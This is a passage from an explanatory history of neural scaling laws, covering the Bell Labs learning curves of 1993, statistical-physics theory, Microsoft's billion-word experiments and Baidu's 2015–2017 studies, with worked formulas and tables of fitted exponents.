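# Who first knew about neural scaling laws: from Baidu in 2017 to DeepMind's Chinchilla in 2022

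## What a scaling law is and what it means to know one first

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how well a neural network will perform from its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers train many small networks, measure their errors and fit a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to predict the error of a network that nobody has trained yet. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, by Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, similarly describes the practice as extrapolation from models that are easier to train.

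Such a formula is useful because training is expensive. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, observe that a laboratory can typically afford to train a very large language model (a network that learns to predict text) only once, so it has to choose the model's size and the amount of training text beforehand. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, report that developers now rely heavily on scaling laws for such decisions. A group that had a good law while its rivals were guessing had an advantage, at least until it published.

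The usual account centers on three laboratories. Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published a large set of measurements in 2017. OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT, published laws for language models in January 2020. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, revised OpenAI's advice in March 2022 with a model named Chinchilla. How far ahead each was depends a lot on what a scaling law must include.

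### The quantities

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, and N is the number of parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time to improve the network's predictions. Not all research groups count parameters the same way. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) leaves out those that represent the vocabulary and the positions of words, because its fits are cleaner without them.

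Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. D stands for the number of tokens in training. In OpenAI's 2020 dataset, words averaged about 1.4 tokens each.

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. This measure is called cross-entropy, and its unit is the nat. If a model always gave the right token a probability of one in twenty, its loss would be about 3.0, and at one in seven it would be about 1.9. Work on images or speech often uses an error rate instead, such as the share of pictures a network labels wrongly.

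Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run. For a transformer, the network design behind most large language models, Kaplan and colleagues estimate it by simple counting. To process one token the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the network, to find out how each parameter ought to change, costs about twice as much again. That gives six operations per parameter per token:

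C ≈ 6·N·D

Training a model of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, operations. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 33 hours. The same number of operations could also train a model of 2 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one of half a billion parameters on 40 billion tokens. The compute-optimal allocation is the split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss.

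### Power laws and the floor beneath them

A power law is a relation of the form y = a·xᵇ. On logarithmic axes it is a straight line with slope b, so anyone who plots error against data this way and sees a straight line can extend it to estimate the error with more data. The exponent b determines how fast the error falls as data or another resource grows.

If the exponent for data is −0.1, ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79, and a hundred times the data multiplies it by about 0.63. Halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or roughly a thousand, times the data. This exponent is realistic, since Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 for language (they omit the minus sign because they put the resource in the denominator). In the Baidu paper, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues found exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, depending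 on the task. Halving the error takes about seven times the data at the steep end of that range and about 20,000 times at the shallow end, which is impractical for most purposes.

A learning curve is a plot of error against the size of the training set. Older papers, including Baidu's, use the term in this sense, but Kaplan and colleagues also use it for a plot of loss against the number of training steps in a single run.

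No model can drive its loss on text to zero, because a writer could often have continued a sentence in several ways. The part of the loss that no amount of scale removes is the irreducible loss. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, a second OpenAI paper, write the law with this floor included:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is the resource that varies, L∞ is the irreducible loss, and only the second term shrinks as x grows. If a model has a loss of 3.0 and 1.7 of that is irreducible, the other 1.3 can still shrink. With an exponent of −0.1, ten times the data reduces it to about 1.03, which brings the total loss to 2.73. A researcher who ignored the irreducible loss would have predicted 2.38.

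The floor is easy to miss when the loss of every model in an experiment is still far above it. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their language results without a floor, though they noted that the trends must level off eventually. Nine months later, Henighan and colleagues estimated floors for images and video. They could not get a meaningful figure for text, even with data from OpenAI's largest language models.

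### Three things a group might have known

Before most of the work in this history, researchers commonly believed that bigger networks and more data help. Hestness and colleagues described this in 2017 as "widely believed". A laboratory might spend more because of that belief, but it could not use the belief to calculate how much improvement the money would buy. The knowledge needed for that calculation has three parts, and a group could have one without the others.

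One part is the data law: error falls as a power law in the amount of training data. In 1993 Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, fitted power laws with a floor to networks that recognised handwritten digits at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Theorists at the time also derived power laws, with exponents of −0.5, −1 or −2. Baidu's review of earlier work adds Banko and Brill's 2001 experiments on choosing between easily confused words and Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. In 2017 Baidu measured learning curves in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and found power laws in all four, with shallower exponents than theory had predicted. Arguably, Bell Labs was first to find the form of the law and Baidu was first to show that it held across deep learning.

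The data law does not settle how large a network to build. For that a group needs a joint formula, which predicts the error from model size and data together and holds up when extended to larger scales. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, working mainly at MIT, proposed a formula whose core, in the letters used above, is

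error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the irreducible error and the other constants come from fitting. They tested it properly. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on a body of Wikipedia text, they fitted it to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full parameter count and an eighth of the data. The mean relative error of its predictions for larger scales was under 5%. They claimed to be the first to publish such a joint form, and on model and data size the dates support them, since OpenAI's paper came out four months later. But their largest language model had 41 million parameters, against 1.5 billion at OpenAI, and they gave no law for compute. If the formula has to cover parameters, data and compute, the first publication is OpenAI's.

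The remaining part is the allocation rule, which fixes how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens. It follows from a joint formula by calculus. With C fixed, D equals C/(6N), so every extra parameter costs some tokens. The loss is lowest where a small further shift towards parameters would gain exactly as much as it lost. Solving for that point in the formula above gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

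If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens should both grow as the square root of compute. If β is 2.7 times α, parameters should grow as C^0.73 and tokens only as C^0.27. The best split is therefore sensitive to the fitted exponents, and a formula can predict the loss well across the experiments it was fitted to while still giving a poor split. The formula also assumes that the other settings were sensible, including the learning-rate schedule, which controls how the size of the training adjustments rises and then falls during a run.

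OpenAI published exponents of 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for tokens in 2020, using a somewhat different formula. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put both close to 0.5 in 2022. For a compute budget a thousand times larger, OpenAI's rule gives about 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the tokens, while DeepMind's gives about 32 times of each. OpenAI therefore published the first allocation rule for language models, but DeepMind's was the first to broadly hold up.

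"Correct" here means only achieving the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute on a given kind of text. It doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate DeepMind's analysis, cites later work in which parameters and tokens still grow roughly in proportion, but fewer tokens per parameter are needed when the text is better.

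Much of the disagreement about who was first goes away once these parts are separated, because the three main claims can all be true. Hestness and colleagues claim to be the first to measure learning curves and model size across many fields. Rosenfeld and colleagues claim to be first with the joint form. Hoffmann and colleagues credit OpenAI with first showing a predictable relation between model size and loss over many orders of magnitude.

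### Evidence for use inside a laboratory

Publication dates show who made a result public first, but not internal use, meaning a group's reliance on a result in its own decisions before publishing it. Outsiders mostly have to infer internal use. *scaling laws*, an undated tutorial, says the laws have "supposedly" become important to how leading laboratories plan their training, and its author admits to having no direct knowledge of this.

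The best evidence is a dated document that connects the result to a decision. The Bell Labs paper is a rare publication that does this. Cortes and colleagues had trained a new network on 12,000 digits and had to decide whether to spend three weeks training it on the full 60,000. They extrapolated that its error would be less than half the old network's, so they ran the full training. Patents, conference submissions and internal memos are also useful because nobody can change them afterwards to fit the outcome. Most of them prove only that someone had written the idea down by a certain date, and showing that anyone acted on it requires separate evidence.

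The next kind of evidence is a trained model's configuration and the date of its training. When a laboratory spends millions on a particular N and D, its choice is some evidence of what it believed. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG, a later model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had about half a token per parameter, and Chinchilla had 20. A team that accepted DeepMind's rule would have had little reason to train Megatron-Turing NLG on so few tokens for its size. Configurations are weaker evidence that a team followed a particular law. Several large models of the period trained on about 300 billion tokens, and a team could have arrived at that figure through OpenAI's formula or by copying GPT-3.

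Statements made at the time rank third. Kaplan and colleagues say in a footnote that the MIT paper appeared after they had completed their own work. The MIT paper dates from September 2019, and OpenAI's web page for its paper, *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020), is dated 23 January 2020. Taken at face value, the footnote means that OpenAI had its results at least four months before it released them. Kaplan and colleagues had an interest in saying so and gave no completion date, but they wrote the footnote when colleagues and rivals could still easily contradict it, and before anyone knew how much the question would matter.

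Recollections from years later rank last as evidence. People tend to remember an insight as earlier and sharper than it was, especially when the idea has since made careers and fortunes. Someone who believed in 2016 that larger models would work better can sincerely remember having known a scaling law. Recollections are still useful when they supply a checkable detail, such as the name of a run or the date of a talk. One limitation of this ranking is that laboratories keep most of their documents private, so a missing record is only weak evidence that a group did not know.

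### The main publications, 1993 to 2022

| Date | Publication | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Cortes and colleagues, Bell Labs | Power law in data with a floor, used to decide on a training run |
| 2001 | Banko and Brill, Microsoft | Apparent power law in data for a language task, on up to a billion words |
| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues, Baidu (Deep Speech 2) | Power law in data for speech recognition |
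| December 2017 | Hestness and colleagues, Baidu | Power laws in data across four fields, with measured exponents |
| September 2019 | Rosenfeld and colleagues, MIT and others | Joint formula for model and data size, tested by extrapolation |
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues, OpenAI | Laws for parameters, data and compute in language models, with an allocation rule that favours parameters |
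| October 2020 | Henighan and colleagues, OpenAI | The same kind of law for images, video and mathematics, with an explicit irreducible loss |
| March 2022 | Hoffmann and colleagues, DeepMind | Allocation rule with parameters and tokens in equal proportion, tested with Chinchilla |

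## Learning curves before 2017: Bell Labs, statistical physics and Microsoft

The learning curve is much older than deep learning. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, trace the idea to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 counted how many repetitions a person needed to memorise increasingly long lists of meaningless syllables. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt used learning curves to analyse the perceptron, an early neural network, though his curves tracked a machine's progress during training. Mathematical work on how error depends on the size of the training set goes back at least to 1965. Learning curves were therefore familiar by 1993, when Bell Labs added a way to predict the unmeasured part of a curve that took little computation.

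### The Bell Labs method

The researchers at Bell Labs had too many candidate networks to train each one on all their data. Cortes and colleagues pointed out that training every candidate on a small sample and keeping the best one can pick the wrong network, because learning curves cross. In their illustration, the classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) with the lowest error at 10,000 examples is a worse choice for anyone with more than 15,000.

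Their alternative was to train each candidate at several small sizes and record two errors each time. The test error, on examples the network has not seen, falls as the training set grows. The training error, on the examples it learned from, rises, because a network of fixed size finds it harder to fit more of them. They modelled both as power laws that approach the same value, a, from opposite sides:

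test error = a + b/D^α

training error = a − c/D^β

Here D is the number of training examples, not tokens. If b equals c and α equals β, the sum of the two errors is 2a at every size, and the difference is 2b/D^α. On logarithmic axes, the sum is a flat line and the difference is a straight line with slope −α. Fitting these two lines to measurements from small training sets therefore gives all three unknowns, a, b and α, and the formula then gives the error for the full training set.

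Suppose a network has a test error of 5% and a training error of 1% after 3,000 examples, and a test error of 4% and a training error of 2% after 12,000. The two errors add up to 6% both times, so a is 3%. The difference between them fell by half, from 4% to 2%, with four times the data, so α is 0.5. At 60,000 examples the difference should be 2% divided by the square root of 5, or about 0.9%, and the test error should be about 3.4%.

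The floor is much easier to find from training and test errors together than from test errors alone. But the method works only for a network that cannot fit its examples perfectly. If a were zero, the formula would give a negative training error. A network large enough to memorise its training set has a training error near zero however many examples the set contains, so the sum of the two errors is roughly the test error, which is not constant.

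Cortes and colleagues first tried the method on simple linear classifiers separating the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Training sets of up to 2,560 examples were enough to predict the rest of the curve very well. A small multi-layer network also gave straight lines. The decision about three weeks of training, described earlier, concerned a modified version of LeNet, the laboratory's digit recogniser, and rested on only three measured points. The error after the full training agreed well with the prediction. Viering and Loog advise keeping some points out of a learning-curve fit and testing the prediction on them. The full run provided one such test, over a factor of five in data.

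The paper also reports that, across three tasks, a higher floor went with a smaller exponent, so harder tasks were also slower to learn. Its authors knew of no theory that explained this.

### What the theorists predicted

Cortes and colleagues justified the power-law form with results from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of a gas from averages over its molecules. Theorists had begun to treat neural networks in a similar way, calculating the average error of networks trained on a given number of random examples. For the tasks Bell Labs cared about, these calculations gave values of α between 1/2 and 1, and the measured values agreed.

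Shun-ichi Amari of the University of Tokyo and his collaborators worked out several such results. *Four Types of Learning Curves* (Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto, 1992) used a simplifying approximation to derive four possible laws. Which one applies depends on whether the machine answers deterministically or with some randomness ("stochastically"), and on whether the examples contain noise.

| Assumptions | Error after D examples | Data needed to halve the error above any floor |
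|---|---|---|
| Deterministic machine, no noise, one correct setting of the parameters | a/D | 2 times |
| Deterministic machine, no noise, a whole region of correct settings | a/D² | 1.4 times |
| Deterministic machine, noisy examples | a/D^½ | 4 times |
| Stochastic machine, noisy examples | c + a/D | 2 times |

The exponent also depended on the training method. In *Learning Curves for Error Minimum and Maximum Likelihood Algorithms*, Kabashima and Shinomoto (1992) found an exponent of −2/3 for a method that directly minimises mistakes. For a method that first fits a probability distribution, they found −1 if the true distribution was among the candidates. If it was not, the exponent was −1/2 and the error generally settled at a higher level. Engineers working with real data could rarely know which of these conditions held.

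One of the results looks surprisingly modern. Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, measured error by the same kind of logarithmic loss that language-model researchers use now. In the letters used here, they proved that

test loss = H₀ + N/(2D)

training loss = H₀ − N/(2D)

where H₀ is the irreducible loss and N is the number of parameters. This is the Bell Labs formula with α equal to 1 and b equal to N/2. Amari's *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993) gives a similar law, N/D, for noiseless yes-or-no problems, whatever the network's architecture.

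The theory therefore included both model size and data a quarter of a century before the joint formulas of 2019 and 2020. But N is in the numerator, so extra parameters make the loss worse. This follows from assuming that some setting of the network reproduces the true source of the data exactly. Only then is N the plain parameter count, and extra parameters are just more numbers to estimate from the same examples. No existing network can reproduce the source of human writing exactly, but a larger network can come closer to it. Because the formula leaves out this benefit, it contains no trade-off between parameters and data from which to derive an allocation rule.

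Amari's group tested its law in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, a mid-1990s paper by Müller, Finke and colleagues that already uses the term "scaling laws". They trained networks of up to 256 parameters on up to 32,768 examples, and each curve took three to five hours on a parallel computer. For a network with 108 parameters, the law predicted a loss above the floor of 54/D, and they measured 57/D. For one with 212 parameters, it predicted 106/D, and they measured 104/D.

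The agreement is impressive, but the examples came from a randomly chosen network with the same design as the one learning from them, so the assumption that fails for real data was guaranteed to hold. Müller and colleagues also found that the loss fell faster than 1/D at intermediate sizes, and they expected the same in almost all practical situations. They proposed measuring a real application next. Baidu later made such measurements on deep networks and found exponents much closer to zero than the theory allowed.

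### Microsoft's billion words

Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research wanted a better grammar checker. They could improve the learning algorithms, design better inputs for them, or give an existing method far more text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), they tried adding text first because it was less expensive to explore.

The task was to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label the data. They collected a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. They trained four fairly simple learning programs on growing portions of this text and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Averaged over ten sets of confusable words, accuracy was still rising at a billion words.

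A companion paper, Banko and Brill's *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, shows how easily a small experiment could mislead. The curve seemed to be flattening out when plotted on a linear axis for the million words that researchers normally used. The ranking of the programs also changed with more data. A very simple program that memorised neighbouring words was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Bell Labs had described this crossing problem eight years earlier, but Banko and Brill's results showed it on real language data and over a much wider range.

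Banko and Brill's accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of the exponent, though they did not fit one themselves. Between a million and a billion words, the error fell from 3.8% to 1.2% for "then" and "than", and from 18.2% to 9.8% for "among" and "between". If each pair of points lies on a power law with no error floor, the exponents are about −0.16 and −0.09. An exponent of −0.5 would have divided the error by about 32 over the same range.

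A floor of errors that more data can't remove could hide a steeper exponent. In the companion paper, Banko and Brill inspected a sample of the mistakes that one program still made after training on a billion words. They judged that 57% came from rare contexts, which more text might fix, and 42% from contexts too ambiguous for the clues the program used. Treating 42% of the remaining error as a floor steepens the two estimates only to about −0.22 and −0.13. Each estimate rests on two points, but both fall within the range of −0.07 to −0.35 that Baidu measured sixteen years later.

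The programs also grew with more training text because they stored more word patterns. Hestness and colleagues later estimated from the published plot that two of the programs grew as roughly the 0.72 power of the amount of data, so ten times the text made them about five times larger. Banko and Brill treated this growth as a storage burden. They did not vary model size separately to measure its effect on accuracy.

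They advised the field to spend more on collecting text and less on comparing algorithms trained on small collections. They estimated that labelling a billion words by hand with parts of speech would cost $15 million if people checked every word, and perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars if software could find and group the errors. They were planning from a learning curve, though they reported no product decision that followed from it.

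### Google's 300 million images

In July 2017, five months before Baidu's paper, a team from Google and Carnegie Mellon University ran a comparable experiment on photographs. Image researchers were still training ever larger networks on the roughly one million pictures in ImageNet. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) instead used an internal Google collection of 300 million images. Their labels were generated automatically, and about a fifth were wrong. The team trained a 101-layer network on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full set, then adapted each version to other tasks, such as finding objects in a scene.

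The scores kept rising, and Sun and colleagues concluded that performance "increases logarithmically" with the amount of data, meaning that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. In a power law, by contrast, each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining error. The two descriptions must eventually diverge, because a score that kept gaining a fixed number of points would pass 100%, but over a limited range they look nearly alike. Between 10 million and 300 million images, an error that starts at 30% and falls with an exponent of −0.1 stays within half a percentage point of the logarithmic line, so four noisy measurements cannot show which description is right.

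Banko and Brill's results had the same ambiguity. They plotted accuracy against the logarithm of the number of words and called the curves "log-linear", but Hestness and colleagues at Baidu thought the results appeared to follow a power law. They also called the Google conclusion curious.

Google's experiment came closer than the earlier ones to showing that data and model size have to grow together. Moving from ImageNet to the 300 million images improved object detection by 3 points with a 152-layer network, but by only 1.87 points with a 50-layer one. An earlier study by others had found no further gain at 100 million images, which Sun and colleagues attributed mainly to its smaller networks. They did not turn this into a formula, and more runs would have taken a lot of computing time, since four passes through the full collection took two months on 50 graphics processors. They had carried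 over their settings from work on a million images, so they thought their results understated the value of data.

### The claim that Bell Labs was first

People now sometimes present the 1993 paper as the discovery of scaling laws, and they have a good case. Cortes and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to small training runs, used it to decide on a large one and then checked the prediction. OpenAI's first fits for language in 2020 did not include a floor. If a scaling law only has to predict error from the amount of data, Bell Labs had one, although the theorists deserve part of the credit for its form.

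The method's main limitation was that it did not account for growth in the network. Each fit applied to one network, and a new design needed new measurements. The floor a also differed from the irreducible loss in later papers, because it included errors caused by that particular network's limitations as well as errors on digits that no reader could identify. A larger network might therefore have lowered it. The method could help to choose between two existing designs, but it could not predict the error of a network ten times larger.

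Compute was also missing from the analysis, even though three weeks of computer time had prompted the work. With a fixed network, the compute needed for one pass through the data grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the question of how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data never came up.

The paper's evidence is also narrow, because every task it identifies is the recognition of handwritten digits. Viering and Loog reviewed decades of results and concluded that no single formula describes all learning curves. Many are power laws or exponentials, and in some cases more data makes a learner worse. A good fit on digits therefore gave little reason to expect the same in translation or speech, so researchers had to measure those directly.

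Bell Labs deserves credit for the extrapolation method and for its earliest use in planning in this history, but not for the laws that OpenAI and DeepMind later used to size their models. There is also little sign that later researchers learned the method from Bell Labs. In their review of earlier work, Hestness and colleagues discuss Amari's theory and compare their procedure to Banko and Brill's, but do not mention the Bell Labs paper.

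## Baidu, 2014 to 2017

Baidu's research on scaling laws grew out of its work on speech recognition. In 2014 it hired Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who had started the Google Brain research group. Baidu gave him $100 million to research and deploy AI, according to the newsletter Big Technology (2025). Ng's team at the Silicon Valley AI Lab in Sunnyvale, California, set out to use deep learning for voice search in Baidu's search engine. Dario Amodei, who had trained in physics and biology, joined the team that November. He later led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

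### The speech curve of 2015

In December 2015 the lab described its second speech recogniser, a neural network that turns recordings directly into English or Mandarin text. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) used 11,940 hours of transcribed English speech, including 8,600 from Baidu's own collections. Amodei's name comes first only because the 34 authors are listed alphabetically.

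To find out how much the data helped, they trained a 68-million-parameter network on random samples of the English speech. They measured the word error rate, roughly the share of words the system gets wrong, on one ordinary set of recordings and one noisy set.

| Hours of training speech | Word error rate, regular recordings | Word error rate, noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% |
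| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% |

Amodei and colleagues reported that the error falls as a power law, by about 40% for every tenfold increase in data, which is an exponent of about −0.22. The error on regular recordings fell by 53% from 120 to 1,200 hours of data and by 39% from 1,200 to 12,000 hours, whereas a plain power law would give the same percentage both times.

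The Bell Labs formula of 1993 fits better than the 40% rule. With a floor of 5.6% and an exponent of −0.46, it comes within a tenth of a percentage point of all five measurements on regular recordings. At 120,000 hours, it predicts an error of about 6.6%, compared with about 5.1% under the 40% rule.

The network's limited size probably caused some of that floor. In a separate experiment on the full data, the researchers raised the number of parameters from 18 million to 100 million, and the error on regular recordings fell from 10.59% to 7.73%. They did not fit a formula to these results. So in 2015 Baidu had published a rough data law for one task and evidence that larger networks helped.

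The researchers concluded that more transcribed speech would keep improving the system. They also suspected that a wider variety of speakers, microphones and background noise would help more than extra hours of similar recordings, but they lacked the labels to test this.

A decade later, Amodei told Big Technology that the work had a big impact on him because he saw "very smooth trends", and the published table supports that description. But when an interviewer for a16z, a venture capital firm, asked what had made him confident that scaling laws would hold, he named GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The speech results may have given him the idea years before he was confident in it.

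### From speech to other fields

By 2016 the lab openly treated computing power as a way to improve accuracy. In a June interview, HPCwire's *Baidu Researcher* (2016), Greg Diamos, a senior researcher there who had previously designed processors at Nvidia, said that faster computers directly improved results such as speech recognition accuracy, though he cited no curve or formula. He saw plenty of room for improvement because Baidu's fastest system for training recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one step at a time) ran about 2,500 times slower than the theoretical peak of the world's fastest computer.

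In a 2024 podcast, Nutanix's *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers*, Diamos recalled that Jesse Engel, a materials scientist on the speech project, tried many settings of the system and produced a plot in which accuracy followed a simple equation in data and model size. By his account, Diamos then took over a group of about 40 researchers, who spent about a year looking for other tasks where the result did not hold.

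Diamos's account is probably right about the origin of the project and less reliable on its details. Deep Speech 2 lists both Engel and Diamos as authors, and the group did publish results for the other tasks he mentions. But he dates that publication to 2016 instead of 2017, and he remembers an equation with one parameter, although each published curve has two fitted constants.

### How the 2017 study worked

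Hestness and colleagues published the results in December 2017. For each task, they took a leading network design and a large dataset, shuffled the data and divided it into samples that roughly doubled in size. The smallest samples might hold 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of the data, and the sizes spanned two or three orders of magnitude. They scored every network on the same validation set, which was kept out of training.

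They began by training many versions of the network on the smallest sample, with different numbers of layers and units, and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. From its size they estimated how large a network the next sample would need, then trained several networks near that size and kept the best. In most cases they also searched for good learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples the network processes between updates). They switched off techniques such as weight decay, which keep a network from fitting its training examples too closely, because these could reduce how much a network of a given size can learn.

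They then joined the best results at each data size into a composite learning curve. The network grew with the data along this curve, whereas Bell Labs had kept the network the same.

For translation, Baidu trained networks of two fixed sizes, with 17 million and 48 million parameters. The error of each approached a floor, and the part above the floor fell with exponents of −0.36 and −0.30. The researchers fitted no floor to the composite curve, which had an exponent of −0.128. This exponent is not directly comparable with the other two, because it describes all of the error and they describe only the part above the floor.

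The study took roughly 50 years of GPU time, equivalent to 50 graphics processors running for a year. Google's run on 300 million images had used about eight years of GPU time. Baidu's longest runs took six weeks, and its largest networks often needed more memory than a GPU had.

### What the curves showed

| Task | Networks | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | LSTM with attention | −0.128 | about 225 times |
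| Predicting the next word | LSTM and recurrent highway network | −0.066 and −0.070 | 36,000 and 20,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | Recurrent highway network | −0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Classifying images | ResNet | −0.309 | about 9 times |
| Recognising speech | Deep Speech 2 and a network with attention | −0.299 and −0.296 | about 10 times |

LSTMs and recurrent highway networks are recurrent neural networks, and ResNet is a neural network for images. The exponents for language are by far the closest to zero. Training on ten times as much data cut the speech recognition error by about half, but cut the loss in next-word prediction by only about 14%.

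The exponent also depended on how the researchers measured error. For the same image networks, it was −0.309 for the share of wrong first guesses and −0.35 for cross-entropy. It was −0.488 when they counted an answer as correct if it was among the network's top five guesses, which is outside the range of −0.07 to −0.35 usually quoted from the paper. The table compares errors in translation and speech with cross-entropy in language modelling, so it gives only a rough ranking of how fast the tasks improve with data.

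The size of the best network also grew more slowly than the dataset. With ten times the data, the best word-level models needed about five to six times as many parameters, and the image networks a little under four times as many. Character-level models needed about six times as many when trained with the SGD algorithm and about eight times as many with the Adam algorithm.

The most surprising result was that a better design lowered the loss curve without making it steeper. LSTMs and recurrent highway networks improved with data at nearly the same rate. A four-layer LSTM was about 1.5% worse than a two-layer one, but made the same relative gains from more data. In character-level language modeling, the Adam optimizer lowered the loss by about 5% at every data size and hardly changed the exponent. Because the slope was so shallow, achieving the same 5% reduction with data alone would have taken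 about 1.7 times as much.

Learning curves had crossed at Bell Labs and Microsoft, but curves with the same slope never cross. If the curves for different designs generally have the same slope, a laboratory can compare designs on a small sample and scale up only the best one, as Hestness and colleagues recommend. The sample still has to be large enough for the network to have learned something. With fewer than about 25 images per class, Baidu's image networks did little better than guessing.

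The evidence for equal slopes is good but narrow, since Baidu tested only two or three designs on some tasks and one on others. The researchers said only that design did not appear to affect the exponent. They could not rule out a steeper curve for a design they had not tried.

There is also some reason to doubt how straight the curves were. Results for the largest samples tended to lie above the line, and for word-level models this began at about 10% of the data. The researchers attributed this to poor settings, and further tuning usually closed much of the gap. Their explanation is plausible, because large networks are harder to train. But this means they tuned hardest where the results departed from the power law, and a curve that was really flattening towards a minimum error would have looked similar at first.

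### What the study left out

Baidu's 2017 study did not test the transformer, which Google researchers introduced the same year. Its networks were also small by later standards. The largest image network had 121 million parameters and the largest speech network 193 million. The word-level models used a vocabulary of only the 10,000 most frequent words.

The study did not give a law for training compute. For each dataset, the researchers looked for the network with the lowest loss, however long it took to train. Its rule for model size therefore does not show how to divide a fixed compute budget.

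A reader could still have treated the size rule as a rule for allocating compute. If parameters (N) grow as the 0.69 power of data (D) and each network sees its data once, the formula for training compute (C) gives N ∝ C^0.41 and D ∝ C^0.59. This split favours data slightly and is closer to DeepMind's later split than to OpenAI's. The similarity is partly luck, because Baidu was not trying to minimise compute. Hestness and colleagues wrote only that their curves might offer a way to estimate the compute needed for a given accuracy.

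### What Baidu used internally

In the 2017 paper, the authors suggest that a team could use the curves to decide whether to collect more data, buy more computing power or accept that it had reached the irreducible error. Chip designers could estimate how much accuracy a faster processor would bring, and might even accept a less precise processor if its speed let developers train larger networks on enough data to recover the lost accuracy. The authors give no example of a decision that Baidu had made with the curves.

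Baidu Research announced the study as a more reliable way to improve products than waiting for new ideas about network design. It also said it hoped to start a broader conversation among researchers about faster progress. So by the end of 2017, Baidu was not treating the data law as a trade secret.

The clearest evidence of use inside the laboratory concerns hardware. In a short paper written around the time of the main study, Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos, in *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*, looked at how many training steps a network needs. They found that larger networks need fewer, roughly according to

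steps ≈ a·D^k₁/N^k₂ + b

where a, b, k₁ and k₂ depend on the task and the network. The time for each step grows in proportion to N. If k₂ is close to 1, doubling the parameters halves the number of steps and doubles the time for each, so the larger network takes no longer to train. In one experiment on the GPUs of the time it even finished sooner. The effect faded beyond a certain size.

Ardalani and colleagues came close to the question that OpenAI answered in 2020, because they studied data, parameters and training time together. But they measured how soon each network came within 1% of its own best loss, using at most a tenth of each dataset, rather than which network had the lowest loss after a fixed amount of compute. They advised hardware designers to make it easier to split one large network across several processors.

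The speech experiments in Baidu's 2017 paper drew on an internal collection of 20,000 hours. That may be no more than Baidu had in 2015, when its English and Mandarin collections came to 21,340 hours, including the 11,940 hours of English used for Deep Speech 2. The 2017 paper does not give the language, so the 20,000 hours do not show that Baidu had seen the scaling curve and collected more speech in response.

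Two years later, three of the researchers used the curves to make forecasts in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019). They asked experts what accuracy they would like to reach and consulted estimates of the irreducible error. They then calculated how much data and how large a network each target would require.

| Task | Best error at the time | Target | More data | More parameters | Projected parameters |
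|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 3.37 nats | 2.48 nats | 100 times | 23 times | 23.8 billion |
| Next character | 1.30 bits | 0.70 bits | 971 times | 456 times | 146 billion |
| Translation | 28% | 12% | 750 times | 90 times | 18.9 billion |
| Speech | 9.5% | 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times | 727 million |
| Images | 19.4% | 5% | 81 times | 12 times | 732 million |

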